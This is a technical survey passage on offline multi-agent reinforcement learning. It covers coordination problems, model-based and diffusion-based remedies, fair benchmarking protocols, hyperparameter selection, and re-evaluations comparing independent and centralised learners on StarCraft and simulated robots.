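In *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem*, Barde, Foerster and colleagues (2024) divide coordination into two tasks. Strategy agreement means that the agents all choose the same team strategy when several are good. Strategy fine-tuning means that they adjust their behaviour to one another once they have chosen. Barde and colleagues argue that agents need to interact to do either.

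Their simplest test gives a reward of 1 when two agents move in the same direction and 0 otherwise. In all three datasets, the recorded agents chose their directions independently, and every combination of directions occurs. The methods in the table are independent behaviour cloning, a multi-agent version of implicit Q-learning with a QMIX-style mixer, and their own MOMA-PPO.

| Data | Agent 1 went right | Agent 2 went right | Cloning | Implicit Q-learning with mixer | MOMA-PPO |
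|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 75% | 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neutral | 50% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Unfavourable | 25% | 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Barde and colleagues did not run independent Q-learning on this game, but its result on the unfavourable data can be derived. Agent 1's partner usually went right, so going right is worth 0.75 to agent 1 and going left is worth 0.25. Agent 2's partner usually went left, so agent 2 prefers left. The agents swap sides and earn 0. The recorded actions were uncorrelated and coverage was complete, so the swap happens only because each agent best-responds to its partner's old behaviour. With a CQL penalty, both agents return to their recorded habits at the same $\alpha$, 0.375, and still earn 0.

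MOMA-PPO lets the agents practise together in a learned model of the environment.

1. It trains seven networks to predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode ends, given the current state and the joint action. It keeps the best five.
2. It starts from a recorded state and lets the current policies act in the model for a few steps.
3. It subtracts a penalty from the reward where the networks disagree, and it stops the episode if they disagree too much.
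4. It updates the policies on these imagined episodes with multi-agent PPO, an online algorithm, and then repeats from step 2.

A harder test uses a two-joint arm that has to reach a target, with one agent controlling each joint. Half the data come from teams that bend the arm clockwise and half from teams that bend it counterclockwise. Scores are scaled so that 1 matches expert play. When both agents saw everything, independent CQL scored 0.48, independent cloning 1.02 and MOMA-PPO 1.07. Cloned agents may have done well because they could infer the convention in use from the way the arm was already bent. When each agent saw only its own joint and the target, independent CQL scored 0.46, independent cloning 0.76 and MOMA-PPO 0.95.

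On a four-legged robot with one agent per leg and partial observation, MOMA-PPO scored only 0.18 with expert data, against 0.54 with medium data. Expert data contain few examples of leg movements other than the expert's, which may leave the learned model too uncertain to be useful. In an XOR dataset with only (A, B) and (B, A), the model would likewise have to extrapolate the reward for (A, A), and only the disagreement penalty would discourage that pair.

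*CODA* changes the data instead. It trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples step by step, on whole recorded episodes of the team. It then steers the generated episodes towards what the current policies would do. The episodes $\tau$ follow approximately the distribution

$$\tilde{p}(\tau)\propto p_{\text{data}}(\tau)\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_t\log\pi(\mathbf{a}_t \mid \mathbf{o}_t)\Big),$$

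where $\mathbf{o}_t$ and $\mathbf{a}_t$ are the team's observations and actions at step $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. As the policies change, so do the generated episodes, and the teammates in the data stop being out of date.

MADDPG trained with this data reached the best outcome in both the product game and Twin Peaks. It failed in both games when trained with the original data or with generated data that was not steered. Steering towards high rewards also failed in Twin Peaks, where all three alternatives ended at (0, 0). High-reward records still come from both peaks, so their average remains near zero. Keeping only the successful episodes in a merged dataset has the same weakness.

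Evidence from larger tasks is limited. The published robot experiment tests only whether steering makes the generated actions more likely under the current policy. Stronger steering raises that likelihood up to a point, then overshoots, and the likelihood collapses. An April 2026 preprint of *CODA* also trained policies on the generated data. Steering cannot supply good joint behaviour that the dataset lacks, and the preprint found the largest gains on datasets that included expert episodes and no advantage over unsteered generation on medium or poor ones.

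All these remedies need records of what the teammates did at the same moment. With only individual records, the practical options are to fix a convention in advance or, if the records identify the team, to train on one team's episodes. The second option leaves a smaller dataset, but every method that Matsunaga and colleagues tried chose the right pair on a Penalty XOR dataset containing only (A, B).

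### When separate learning is safe

In a one-step task, separate learning works if the reward is the sum of the agents' contributions, $f_1(a_1)+\dots+f_n(a_n)$, and the recorded actions are independent given what each agent sees. Agent $i$'s learned value is then $f_i(a_i)$ plus a constant, so it ranks the agent's actions correctly.

The second condition matters even when the reward requires no coordination. Suppose agent 1 adds 1 to the reward by choosing A, agent 2 adds 3 by choosing B, and their other choices add nothing. The best pair, (A, B), earns 4. In the data, each agent chose A and B equally often, but they made the same choice 90% of the time. Because of this correlation, agent 1's records give an average reward of $1+0.1\times3=1.3$ for A and $0.9\times3=2.7$ for B, so it chooses B. Agent 2 also chooses B, and the team earns 3. Value decomposition solves this game because a sum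 of individual values can represent the reward exactly and the data include all four pairs.

Small interactions between agents cause limited losses. If the reward also has a term that depends on the combination of actions but is at most $\varepsilon$ in size, each agent's values are off by at most $\varepsilon$, apart from the constant. Its choice can reduce its own contribution by up to $2\varepsilon$, and the interaction term can reduce the reward by another $2\varepsilon$. With $n$ agents and independently recorded actions, the team loses at most $2(n+1)\varepsilon$. For two agents and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, that is 0.3. In tasks with many steps, the agents' effects on one another's future situations must also be small, and losses can add up over time.

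The theory of low interaction rank covers rewards between these extremes. Zhan, Fujimoto and colleagues developed it in *Exploiting Structure in Offline Multi-Agent RL* (2024). A function has low interaction rank if it is a sum of terms that each involve only a few agents, for instance

$$Q(\mathbf{a})=\sum_i g_i(a_i)+\sum_{i<j}g_{ij}(a_i,a_j).$$

Such functions are much more robust to distribution shift because the data only have to cover the action combinations within small groups of agents. With five agents and five actions each, a pair of agents has 25 possible action combinations, while the whole team has 3,125. The theory shows that critics of this form, combined with regularisation and a suitable learning rule, allow efficient decentralised learning from fixed data.

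Independent Q-learning can still fail despite that result. The XOR reward involves only two agents, so a large team of many such pairs would have a low interaction rank, yet it would still fail if every agent learned alone. Low rank makes the joint values easier to learn, but the critic still has to include the pairwise terms.

Results on more realistic tasks are similar, with exceptions. Matsunaga and colleagues compared OMAR and AlberDICE on robots delivering goods in a simulated warehouse. On a map with mostly wide passages, OMAR scored 14.4 with four robots and 16.1 with six, slightly above AlberDICE's 13.1 and 15.7. On a map with more narrow passages, AlberDICE scored higher for every team size, with 9.7 against 8.4 for six robots. But with only two robots on the wide map, where collisions should matter least, OMAR scored 6.8 against AlberDICE's 11.2, so congestion cannot explain all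 the differences.

### Tests to run before a large benchmark

Penalty XOR takes seconds to run and has known answers. The table gives the exact values and outcomes for independent Q-learning without a penalty.

| Records, in equal parts | Value of A | Value of B | Agents choose | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB, BA | 1 | 1 | Tie | Depends on tie-breaking |
| AA, AB, BA | 0.5 | 1 | B, B | −2 |
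| AA, AB, BA, BB | 0.5 | −0.5 | A, A | 0 |

An independent learner that earns 1 on the second or third dataset is probably getting information about its teammates through a bug or an undocumented connection. A centralised method that does not earn 1 on all three has not solved the problem, whatever its critic takes as input. The tied dataset needs at least ten runs, since the chance of ten lucky successes in a row is about 0.1%. Bridge is a good next step because it adds movement and timing.

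The builder should also test the real dataset before training the agents. The builder can train one cloned policy to predict each agent's action from its history, and another that also takes the teammates' current actions as input. If the second is much more accurate on held-out episodes, the recorded agents coordinated through information that the learned agents will not have. In the evenly split XOR data, accuracy would rise from 50% to 100%. This test needs joint records, and it detects correlation without showing whether the reward depends on it.

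After training, the builder can check without a simulator how often the team chooses unsupported joint actions. Matsunaga and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on recorded states and joint actions. Its error is larger on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. They set an error threshold that only 0.1% of recorded joint actions exceeded, then tested the joint actions that each method chose in recorded states. The results below are from the StarCraft scenario 8m_vs_9m.

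| Method | Unsupported joint actions | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.1% | 48% |
| AlberDICE | 4.8% | 67% |
| OMAR | 16.5% | 45% |
| ICQ | 54.7% | 12% |

A high rate of joint actions outside the dataset is a warning sign, but a lower rate does not necessarily mean better performance. Behavior cloning almost never chose such actions, yet it won fewer battles than AlberDICE, which chose them more often.

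With a simulator, the builder can also test mixed teams, taking each agent from a different training run. Agents that learned independently should do about as well in mixed teams as with partners from their own run. If the original teams do much better, shared parameters or a shared random seed probably coordinated them.

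## Running a fair comparison

Once the baseline passes small tests like these, it is ready to be compared with other methods, but the design of the comparison can determine which method performs best. Formanek and colleagues proposed a protocol for offline team learning after auditing the five papers whose multi-agent CQL baselines differed.

### What the audit found

The five groups used twelve StarCraft scenarios between them, and no scenario was common to all five. Four groups used 2s3z, while six scenarios appeared in only one paper each. Four groups trained with five random seeds, and the fifth did not state how many it used. None controlled for how many policies it had tried in the simulator before choosing which results to report.

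For three of the papers, Formanek and colleagues ran significance tests on the published tables and counted the datasets on which each paper's new method was significantly better than every method it was compared with.

| New method | Datasets | Significantly best |
|---|---|---|
| OMAR | 12 | 2 |
| CFCQL | 32 | 10 |
| OMIGA | 24 | 3 |

That is 15 of 68 comparisons. The counts do not show that the methods are equally good, because a comparison over five seeds can miss a real difference. If two methods have the same standard deviation over five seeds each, their averages must differ by about 1.46 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. With ten seeds each, a difference of 0.94 standard deviations is enough. Practice has been slow to change. For example, Kim and Sycara, writing after the audit, still averaged their particle-task results over five seeds.

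### The protocol and its reasons

Formanek and colleagues recommend testing on at least two or three environments, with three or four scenarios in each, because a method can suit the peculiarities of one benchmark. CFCQL, for example, wins StarCraft battles but fails on Bridge. The scenarios should overlap with those used in earlier work and use the standard version of the environment.

The comparison should use at least one dataset of good behaviour and one of mixed quality. A method can succeed on good data by copying it, so the mixed data are needed to test whether the method can separate good behaviour from bad. Behaviour cloning should nearly always be among the three or four baselines. A strong CQL penalty also leads to copying, so without a cloning run nobody can tell whether the value estimates contributed anything.

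Every method should get the same number of training updates in a given environment, and the researcher should fix that number in advance. Some methods can take longer per update than others, so a report should also give the hardware used and the hours of training.

Each evaluation should run for 32 episodes. For a team that wins half its battles, the win rate over 32 episodes has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Ten seeds give 320 episodes in total and reduce the standard error to about 3 points, not counting real differences between the teams trained from different seeds.

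This noise is one reason to report the final score as well as the best score during training. If ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50%, the best measured win rate will average about 64%. The two scores can also rank methods differently. On good data for a four-agent simulated ant, independent DDPG with cloning finished at 267 and MADDPG with CQL at 103, but their best scores were 978 and 1,191. A report should also define "best", since two of the maximum scores in the same table are lower than the corresponding final scores.

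For significance, Formanek and colleagues use a two-sided t-test that allows the two methods to have different spreads:

$$t=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}},$$

where $\bar x$ is a method's average score, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ its number of seeds. On good data for 2s3z, independent Q-learning with CQL averaged 19.60 with a standard deviation of 0.92, and behaviour cloning averaged 18.18 with 1.06. With ten seeds each, $t$ is 3.2, well above the threshold of about 2.1. The published table nevertheless marks the difference as not significant, which is the answer the formula gives for five seeds. Readers can only catch such discrepancies if a report gives the averages, standard deviations and number of seeds.

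If two methods are equally good, testing them at the 5% level on each of 40 datasets will still produce about two significant differences by chance. The seeds change only the training, so a difference that is significant across ten seeds may not hold on another dataset with the same label.

### How the stopping point changed the winner on 8m

Formanek and colleagues trained behaviour cloning and QMIX with CQL on medium data for 8m, using ten seeds. QMIX with CQL was ahead after 25,000 updates, but its performance then deteriorated, and behaviour cloning was ahead by 50,000. A researcher could have published either result as a ten-seed comparison in which both algorithms trained for the same number of updates.

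Repeated optimisation against the same value estimates is a likely cause of the decline, though the experiment does not identify the cause. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) often saw single-agent learners improve and then crash as errors in the value estimates built up from round to round. Behaviour cloning estimates no values, so it cannot fail in this way. QMIX's mixing network may be another source of instability.

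Stopping at 25,000 updates would be fair if the researcher had chosen that point in advance or from the dataset alone. Choosing it from a curve of returns requires testing every checkpoint in the environment, which an offline method isn't supposed to need. Formanek and colleagues recommend plotting such curves for analysis but not using them to influence training.

### Why the learner's own values mislead

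Without an environment, choosing the penalty weight $\alpha$ by training with several values and keeping the run with the highest predicted return can fail, even if the learner makes no estimation errors, because $\alpha$ changes the predictions. In the earlier five-action example, a learner with an $\alpha$ of 0.5 chooses the action worth 10 but values it at 8.5, while one with an $\alpha$ of 2 chooses the action worth 8 and values it at 9.2. Comparing predictions would favour the second run, which earns 2 less.

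Estimation errors add to the problem, since a run that overestimates its values also predicts a high return. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 single-agent policies on each of their simulated control tasks and compared predicted returns with actual ones. On tasks with a humanoid body, a method with no constraint keeping it close to the data ranked best by its own value estimates but performed worst. Ranking policies by average learning error also worked poorly, probably because that error measures the quality of the value estimates more than the quality of the policy.

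Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) makes the predictions more comparable. It freezes a trained policy $\pi$, sets aside the values that came with it, and trains a new critic with the target

$$y=r+\gamma\,\bar Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

The target has no maximum and the loss has no penalty, so $\alpha$ affects the result only through the policy. Each policy's score is the new critic's average value at the start of recorded episodes. In Paine and colleagues' tests, FQE greatly reduced overestimation. For policies trained to stay close to the data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual returns was above 0.9 on most tasks, where 1 means both rank the policies in the same order. The correlation remained low for the unconstrained method on the humanoid tasks.

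FQE also has its own settings that must be chosen, such as the network size and learning rate. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Jiang, 2021) calls this a "chicken-and-egg situation" and proposes a selection method without such settings, tested on single-agent tasks such as Atari games. A builder who uses FQE should at least evaluate every candidate with the same FQE configuration.

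### Evaluating several changed agents at once

Evaluating a team requires accounting for all the agents' new policies together, but FQE with independent critics evaluates each agent beside its recorded teammates. In the Penalty XOR dataset with equal numbers of (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A), independent FQE predicts a payoff of 1 for both agents if they choose (B, B). If they choose (A, B), it predicts 0.5 for one agent and 1 for the other, an average of 0.75. It therefore ranks (B, B), which earns −2, above (A, B), which earns 1.

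A joint critic can put every agent's new action in the target:

$$y=r+\gamma\,\bar Q\big(s',\pi_1(h_1'),\dots,\pi_n(h_n')\big).$$

It values (A, B) correctly but has no record of (B, B), so it has to guess.

Importance sampling reweights the recorded returns and needs no critic. The weight is the probability of the recorded actions under the new policies divided by their probability under the old ones. For a team, the agents' ratios multiply, and *Off-Policy Multi-Agent Decomposed Policy Gradients* (2020) points out that the variance of the product grows exponentially with the number of agents. In the earlier example of five agents with five actions each, if the new policies are deterministic, the few records that match their actions get a weight of 3,125 for a single step.

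Recent work on choosing models or policies for teams is limited. *Rank Without an Oracle* (Wang, Cao and Tang, 2026) studies one-shot games in which a learner must decide how many agents' actions each term of its reward model should combine. It shows why error on held-out records is a poor guide to this choice. Suppose a model omits a term that matters only when two agents both choose a certain action, and each chose it independently in 10% of the records. The omission affects 1% of recorded play. If the first agent now always chooses that action and the second behaves as before, the omission affects 10% of play. Had the first agent never chosen the action in the records, reweighting them could not reveal the error.

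Wang and colleagues' method tests every candidate model on the behaviour that all the candidates would lead to, and selects no model if the data cover that behaviour too thinly. In three-player games with two actions each, it selected a model in 92% of the cases where the data contained every necessary action, and never in the others. In a harder test, where none of the candidates could represent the true rewards, the method used held-out error as a fallback when it selected no model. This combination did better on average than held-out error alone, but worse in 26% of games. The method needs the exact probabilities with which the recorded agents acted, which few real datasets include.

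*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) offers evidence from a more realistic team task, in which buses learn how long to wait at stops. The experimenters trained policies with many settings, then ranked them by the critic's average value at the end of training. The rank correlation with actual returns in a simulator was 0.67. Here the critics underestimated the returns, so the direction of the error depends on the data. The policies fell into two clear groups, one of which had learned nothing, and much of the correlation may come from telling the two groups apart.

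Among the five highest-ranked bus policies, the variation in the gaps between buses ranged from 98 to 125 seconds, compared with 96 for the best policy overall. The ranking produced a useful shortlist, but choosing just one policy from it could have given a noticeably worse result than the best available. The buses shared one policy and trained with a centralised critic, so the result may not carry over to independent critics.

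Other methods solve parts of the problem. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) chooses a policy for one agent among uncoordinated teammates, but it needs a list of the possible teammate types. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment to test hyperparameters for an agent that then learns online. A team that used such a model would have the same problem as MOMA-PPO with unsupported joint actions.

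With joint records, a reasonable procedure for choosing $\alpha$ is as follows.

1. Fix a short list of $\alpha$ values and one stopping point before training.
2. Discard runs whose value estimates exceed the possible maximum or are still climbing steadily.
3. Measure how often each team chooses unsupported joint actions in recorded states, and discard teams above a limit chosen in advance.
4. Rank the remaining teams by FQE with a joint critic.
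5. Keep the highest-ranked team, or a shortlist if a few real trials are possible.

If several stopping points seem plausible, the saved checkpoints can go through the same steps as extra candidates. Setting the limit in step 3 takes judgement. If every team exceeds it, the data are not sufficient to choose between them.

Steps 3 and 4 are impossible with only individual records, so the best option is to carry over settings from a similar task that has a simulator. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) uses one configuration for each family of single-agent tasks, on the grounds that tuning on every dataset gives results too optimistic for practical offline use.

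### Stating the tuning budget

Tuning in the environment is acceptable if researchers report how much they did. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) defines the budget as the number of trained policies a researcher tries in the environment. Testing four values of $\alpha$ at ten checkpoints each uses a budget of 40, even if the paper reports only one result.

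They recommend reporting the expected best score for every budget. If $N$ settings produced returns $V_1\le\dots\le V_N$, the expected best of $B$ random picks is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^B-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^B\right].$$

The printed formula has an extra factor of $1/N$, which an implementer should leave out. For returns of 8, 12 and 16, the corrected formula gives 12 with one pick, 13.8 with two and 14.7 with three. It never reaches 16 because it can pick the same setting more than once. With so few settings, averaging over distinct picks makes more sense and gives 12, 14.7 and 16. This requires no new training, only the scores of all the settings, including the bad ones.

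The number of policies tried can change which method looks better. On a single-agent hopping robot, the expected best score with one policy was 1,794 for behaviour cloning and 1,773 for CQL, and with three it was 2,179 and 2,072. Cloning had only three settings to try. CQL had more, and was ahead with eight policies, at 2,391, and reached 2,832 with 30. A paper that reported only the best scores would compare 2,832 with 2,179 and omit that CQL had ten times as many attempts.

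Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also found that picking policies at random could compete with FQE and other selection methods when the budget was small. Anyone proposing a selection method should therefore compare it with random picks. The expected best score does not count the harm done by bad policies during the trials, which matters for buses or vehicles on real roads.

Unequal tuning is easy to overlook. Formanek and colleagues kept the settings of their independent DDPG baseline fixed, but they chose a different level of penalty noise for each type of robot when running MADDPG with CQL, which was sensitive to that noise. A comparison between the two therefore favours MADDPG slightly. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a stricter rule for single-agent work, in which each algorithm keeps one range of hyperparameters across several datasets. When some real trials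 are available, *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs them on the candidate with the highest plausible future performance and switches when another looks more promising.

### Runs that isolate causes

A new method may beat the independent baseline because of its critic, penalty, inputs or tuning. Finding out which requires training every version in the same code and changing one part at a time. Lee and colleagues did this with four kinds of critic, three learning targets and two policy updates, in 16,384 runs. They left out conservative penalties, which they considered a poor fit for later online learning, and reported the best result over several weights in the policy update.

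For an independent baseline, the essential set has eight versions: independent, summed, mixed and joint critics, each with and without the CQL penalty. The penalty has to mean the same thing in each. The simplest choice is to vary one agent's action at a time, as CFCQL does. With a summed critic, the teammates' values then cancel:

$$\log\sum_b \exp\Big(Q_i(h_i,b)+\sum_{j\ne i}Q_j(h_j,a_j)\Big)-\sum_jQ_j(h_j,a_j)=\log\sum_b\exp Q_i(h_i,b)-Q_i(h_i,a_i).$$

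The right-hand side is the independent learner's penalty, so the two versions differ only in their squared errors. The balance between error and penalty may still differ, because one team error replaces several individual ones. Each critic should therefore have its own $\alpha$, chosen from the same list of values with the same tuning budget.

The critics' inputs should match as well. If the mixing network receives the full state, the comparison should include an independent critic that also receives it. A joint critic with discrete actions is practical only for small teams, since 3m has 729 joint actions and 5m_vs_6m has 248,832. Choosing its best joint action can also require every agent's observations, so the joint critic should train policies that act separately, and the other critics should train their policies the same way.

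| Comparison | Likely meaning of a higher score for the first |
|---|---|
| Independent with penalty, behaviour cloning | The value estimates improve on imitation |
| Independent with penalty, independent without | Unfamiliar individual actions caused errors |
| Summed, independent | Correlations in the data misled the separate critics |
| Mixed, summed | The reward depends on combinations that a sum cannot represent |
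| Joint, mixed | The team must choose between conventions, which a monotonic mixer cannot represent |
| Joint with penalty, joint without | Unsupported joint actions caused errors |

These interpretations need to be checked against the value estimates. If the mixed critic performs worse than the summed one while its value estimates grow without limit, the cause is instability, so the result does not show that the task is additive.

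The penalty's effect can also differ between critics. Suppose it raises the independent score from 8 to 11 and the joint score from 3 to 12. The joint critic gains 6 more points than the independent critic. Since an independent critic never evaluates joint actions, this difference suggests that unsupported joint actions were a large part of the joint critic's problem.

A one-step learner is a useful extra control. It trains its critic on the SARSA target, then improves the policy once, under a constraint that keeps it near the data. On medium Hopper data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues scored 83.3 with one step and 54.2 with repeated improvement in the same code. On random HalfCheetah data, repeated improvement scored higher, 16.3 to 6.9. If the one-step version of an independent learner outperforms the full version, repeated improvement is probably lowering performance.

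Testing the eight versions, behaviour cloning and the one-step learner with ten seeds and a single $\alpha$ takes 100 runs per dataset. Formanek and colleagues' baselines took between 20 minutes and 4 hours per run on a laptop graphics card, so the 100 runs would probably take roughly 33 to 400 hours. A builder who doesn't have time for that on every dataset should do the full set of runs on one good and one mixed dataset, and only the main comparison on the others.

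## What comparisons with centralised methods show

CFCQL and OMIGA, both introduced in 2023, outperformed independent learners by large margins in their original papers. In 2024, simple baselines, most of them independent, matched or beat the best published score on 35 of 47 datasets. In a much larger experiment in 2026, a centralised critic with a mixing network performed better. The studies compared different algorithms under different conditions, so their results contradict each other less than they seem to.

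### How the centralised methods limit extrapolation

MAICQ, published in 2021, extends ICQ to teams. It builds a team value from individual values, and its learning target uses only next actions from the dataset, with more weight on actions with higher estimated values. If two equally common recorded actions have values of 4 and 6, and each weight is proportional to the exponential of the value, the weighted average is 5.76, closer to the higher value than the plain average of 5. If an action missing from the dataset had an estimated value of 9, that estimate would set the target in ordinary Q-learning but have no effect on it in MAICQ.

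OMIGA also trains its values on recorded actions only. It converts a penalty on the whole team for departing from the recorded joint policy into a separate penalty for each agent. The weights that combine the agents' values into a team value also determine how strongly each agent's policy favours its better recorded actions, so team information reaches the individual policies. OMIGA's advantage over its predecessor, MAICQ, was modest. Formanek and colleagues calculated that MAICQ was statistically tied with the best method on 18 of the 24 datasets in the OMIGA paper.

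Methods based on CQL can choose actions outside the dataset if the estimated gain outweighs the penalty. Multi-agent CQL, as Shao and colleagues define it, penalises rare joint actions, while their CFCQL penalises changes to one agent's action at a time.

MADDPG with CQL applies the CQL penalty to MADDPG's joint critic. In the version by Formanek and colleagues, the learner creates 10 joint actions by adding random noise to the actions the current policies would take. It lowers the values of these joint actions and raises the value of the joint action recorded in the dataset, with a CQL weight of 3. The best standard deviation for the noise was 0.1 on Ant, 0.2 on Hopper and 0.3 on HalfCheetah. Sampling near the policies' own choices directs the penalty at the overestimates the policies are most likely to exploit, whereas most uniformly sampled joint actions would be ones the policies were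 not about to take.

### Early results against independent learners

Shao and colleagues compared centralised and independent methods on a simulated cheetah controlled by two agents. The table gives normalised scores averaged over five seeds. "Implicit Q-learning" here is an independent version, in which each agent learns alone.

| Method | Training | Random | Medium-replay | Medium | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
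| CFCQL | Centralised | 39.7 | 59.5 | 80.5 | 118.5 |
| MAICQ | Centralised | 7.4 | 35.6 | 73.6 | 110.6 |
| Multi-agent CQL | Centralised | 5.3 | 37.0 | 51.5 | 50.1 |
| Independent CQL | Independent | 7.4 | 41.2 | 50.4 | 64.2 |
| OMAR | Independent | 13.5 | 57.7 | 80.4 | 113.5 |
| TD3+BC | Independent | 7.4 | 27.1 | 75.5 | 114.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning | Independent | 7.4 | 58.8 | 81.3 | 115.6 |

On expert data, independent CQL scored 64.2 and the centralised method CFCQL scored 118.5. However, centralised multi-agent CQL scored only 50.1, and the other three independent methods came within 5 points of CFCQL. One of those three, OMAR, scored 113.5, although it trains its critic with the same loss as independent CQL and adds only a search for better actions. Independent CQL's low score therefore probably came from how its policies followed the critic and had little to do with independence.

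Random data are an exception, with CFCQL scoring 39.7 and no independent method scoring above 13.5. Multi-agent CQL, which is also centralised, scored only 5.3, so centralised training was not enough by itself.

The gap was wider on StarCraft. Averaged over sixteen datasets, CFCQL won 54% of battles and MAICQ won 36%. OMAR, the only independent learner with a CQL penalty in that comparison, won 21%.

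Jiang and Lu corrected independent CQL agents for transition bias, and these agents performed about as well as MAICQ on two StarCraft replay datasets. The independent agents had less information than MAICQ, because Jiang and Lu split the data from the MAICQ paper into individual records that left out teammates' actions. The evidence is limited to learning curves on those two datasets.

### The 2024 re-evaluation

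Formanek and colleagues trained their own baselines on the datasets that earlier papers had used. They used independent Q-learning with CQL on StarCraft and independent DDPG with cloning on the landmark-covering task. On the simulated robots, they used both independent DDPG and MADDPG with CQL. For each dataset, they compared their best baseline with the best average score published in the earlier papers.

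| Task and source of data | Datasets | Matched or beaten | By an independent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark covering, OMAR paper | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-agent HalfCheetah, OMAR paper | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Simulated robots, OMIGA paper | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| StarCraft, OMIGA paper | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| StarCraft, CFCQL paper | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 47 | 35 | 30 |

Independent baselines alone reached the published level on 30 datasets, and MADDPG with CQL reached it on the other five. Choosing the better of two baselines after seeing their scores gives the baselines some advantage, but the published result used for each dataset was also the best of several methods.

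A baseline "matched" a published score if a t-test found no significant difference. Of the 35 results, 19 were significantly better than the best published average and 16 matched it. Counting some of these as matches favours the baseline. On medium data for 6h_vs_8z, the baseline won 32% of battles and the best published method won 43%, but the baseline's results varied so much between seeds that the difference was not significant.

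Independent Q-learning clearly won on some datasets, including good data from the StarCraft scenario corridor, where the version with CQL averaged 19.06 and OMIGA, the best published method, averaged 15.88. On good data for 5m_vs_6m, the scores were 12.4 and 8.3. The clearest loss was on medium data for 2s3z, where the independent learner won 16% of battles and CFCQL won 40%.

The StarCraft win rates, averaged by type of data, show where the independent learner gained and lost. Each row except the last covers the same four scenarios.

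| Data | Independent Q-learning with CQL | CFCQL | MAICQ | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 82% | 88% | 70% | 84% |
| Medium | 20% | 35% | 17% | 23% |
| Medium-replay | 26% | 28% | 17% | 16% |
| Mixed | 73% | 67% | 42% | 28% |
| All sixteen datasets | 50% | 54% | 36% | 38% |

The simple learner did slightly worse than CFCQL and much better than MAICQ. It also did far better than OMAR, although both are independent learners with a CQL penalty. On mixed data for 3s_vs_5z, it won 67% of battles and OMAR won none. How the methods were implemented and whether they used Q-learning or a policy network evidently mattered more here than whether training was centralised.

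The independent learner compares less well with cloning. It was much better on mixed data but slightly worse on expert and medium data. When it matches a centralised method on expert data, the reason may therefore be only that both methods copied a good team.

### Independent DDPG and MADDPG on the same robots

Formanek and colleagues also ran independent DDPG and MADDPG in their own code on Ant and HalfCheetah, so this comparison does not rely on copied scores. The table gives the average final return and standard deviation over ten seeds.

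| Robot | Data | Independent DDPG with cloning | MADDPG with CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two agents | Good | 485 ± 509 | 1,803 ± 546 |
| | Medium | 891 ± 235 | 1,053 ± 182 |
| | Poor | 889 ± 111 | 504 ± 126 |
| Ant, four agents | Good | 267 ± 75 | 103 ± 604 |
| | Medium | 970 ± 175 | 1,395 ± 351 |
| | Poor | 839 ± 59 | −1,464 ± 1,628 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | Good | 5,412 ± 501 | 3,876 ± 996 |
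| | Medium | 2,820 ± 106 | 2,331 ± 277 |
| | Poor | 677 ± 59 | −36 ± 33 |

Independent DDPG had a higher average than MADDPG on six of the nine datasets, including all the HalfCheetah datasets and all the poor ones. MADDPG did better on three of the four good and medium Ant datasets. On the fourth, MADDPG's results varied so widely that its lower average is only weak evidence that it performs worse there.

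The two algorithms differ in both their critics and how they stay close to the data. MADDPG's collapse on poor data could come from its joint critic or from a CQL penalty that was too weak for that data. The cloning term may also have kept independent DDPG stable. Running both critics with both kinds of regularisation would separate these explanations.

The StarCraft half of the same benchmark compares behaviour cloning with independent Q-learning that uses CQL. The independent learner had the higher average on eight of nine datasets, including 19.1 against 10.7 on medium data for 8m. With this code and these datasets, it outperformed behaviour cloning more often than results on the CFCQL datasets would suggest.

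### Limits of the 35-of-47 result

The copied scores are the most serious limitation. Formanek and colleagues copied them because much of the original code was missing or incomplete, and they thought this was fairer than reimplementing other people's methods. But this compares one group's careful implementations with other groups' published numbers, and careful implementation can help centralised methods just as much. On expert Ant data, the OMIGA paper reported 1,042 for multi-agent CQL, with a standard deviation of 2,022. In the re-evaluation, MADDPG with CQL, a centralised algorithm that could also be called multi-agent CQL, averaged 2,053, with a standard deviation of 12.

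Each independent baseline includes a CQL penalty or a cloning term, so the result does not support plain independent Q-learning. The unconstrained DDPG agents that Jiang and Lu trained did worse than the behaviour policy.

The twelve robot datasets from the OMIGA paper also use the altered environment in which every agent sees everything. This removes one of the main reasons for centralised training, but independent DDPG still matched the published level on only five of the twelve.

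Formanek and colleagues compared the methods on the 47 datasets they could obtain and run. They could not run eight datasets from two other particle tasks, and CFCQL has the highest published average on all eight. But CFCQL also had the highest published average on three of the four landmark-covering datasets, where the baseline beat it easily, so the baseline might or might not have beaten it on the missing eight.

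Some of the winning scores are surprisingly high. On the landmark-covering task, where 100 means expert play, independent DDPG scored 130 with random data but only 105 with expert data. This baseline is based on the single-agent method TD3+BC, and an earlier team version of TD3+BC had scored 9.8 on the same random data. Jin and Montana's newer method reached 77.7 on it in 2025. A score above 100 is possible because the "expert" is a trained team that may have room to improve. But such a large gap between closely related algorithms suggests that something in the implementation or the environment also changed.

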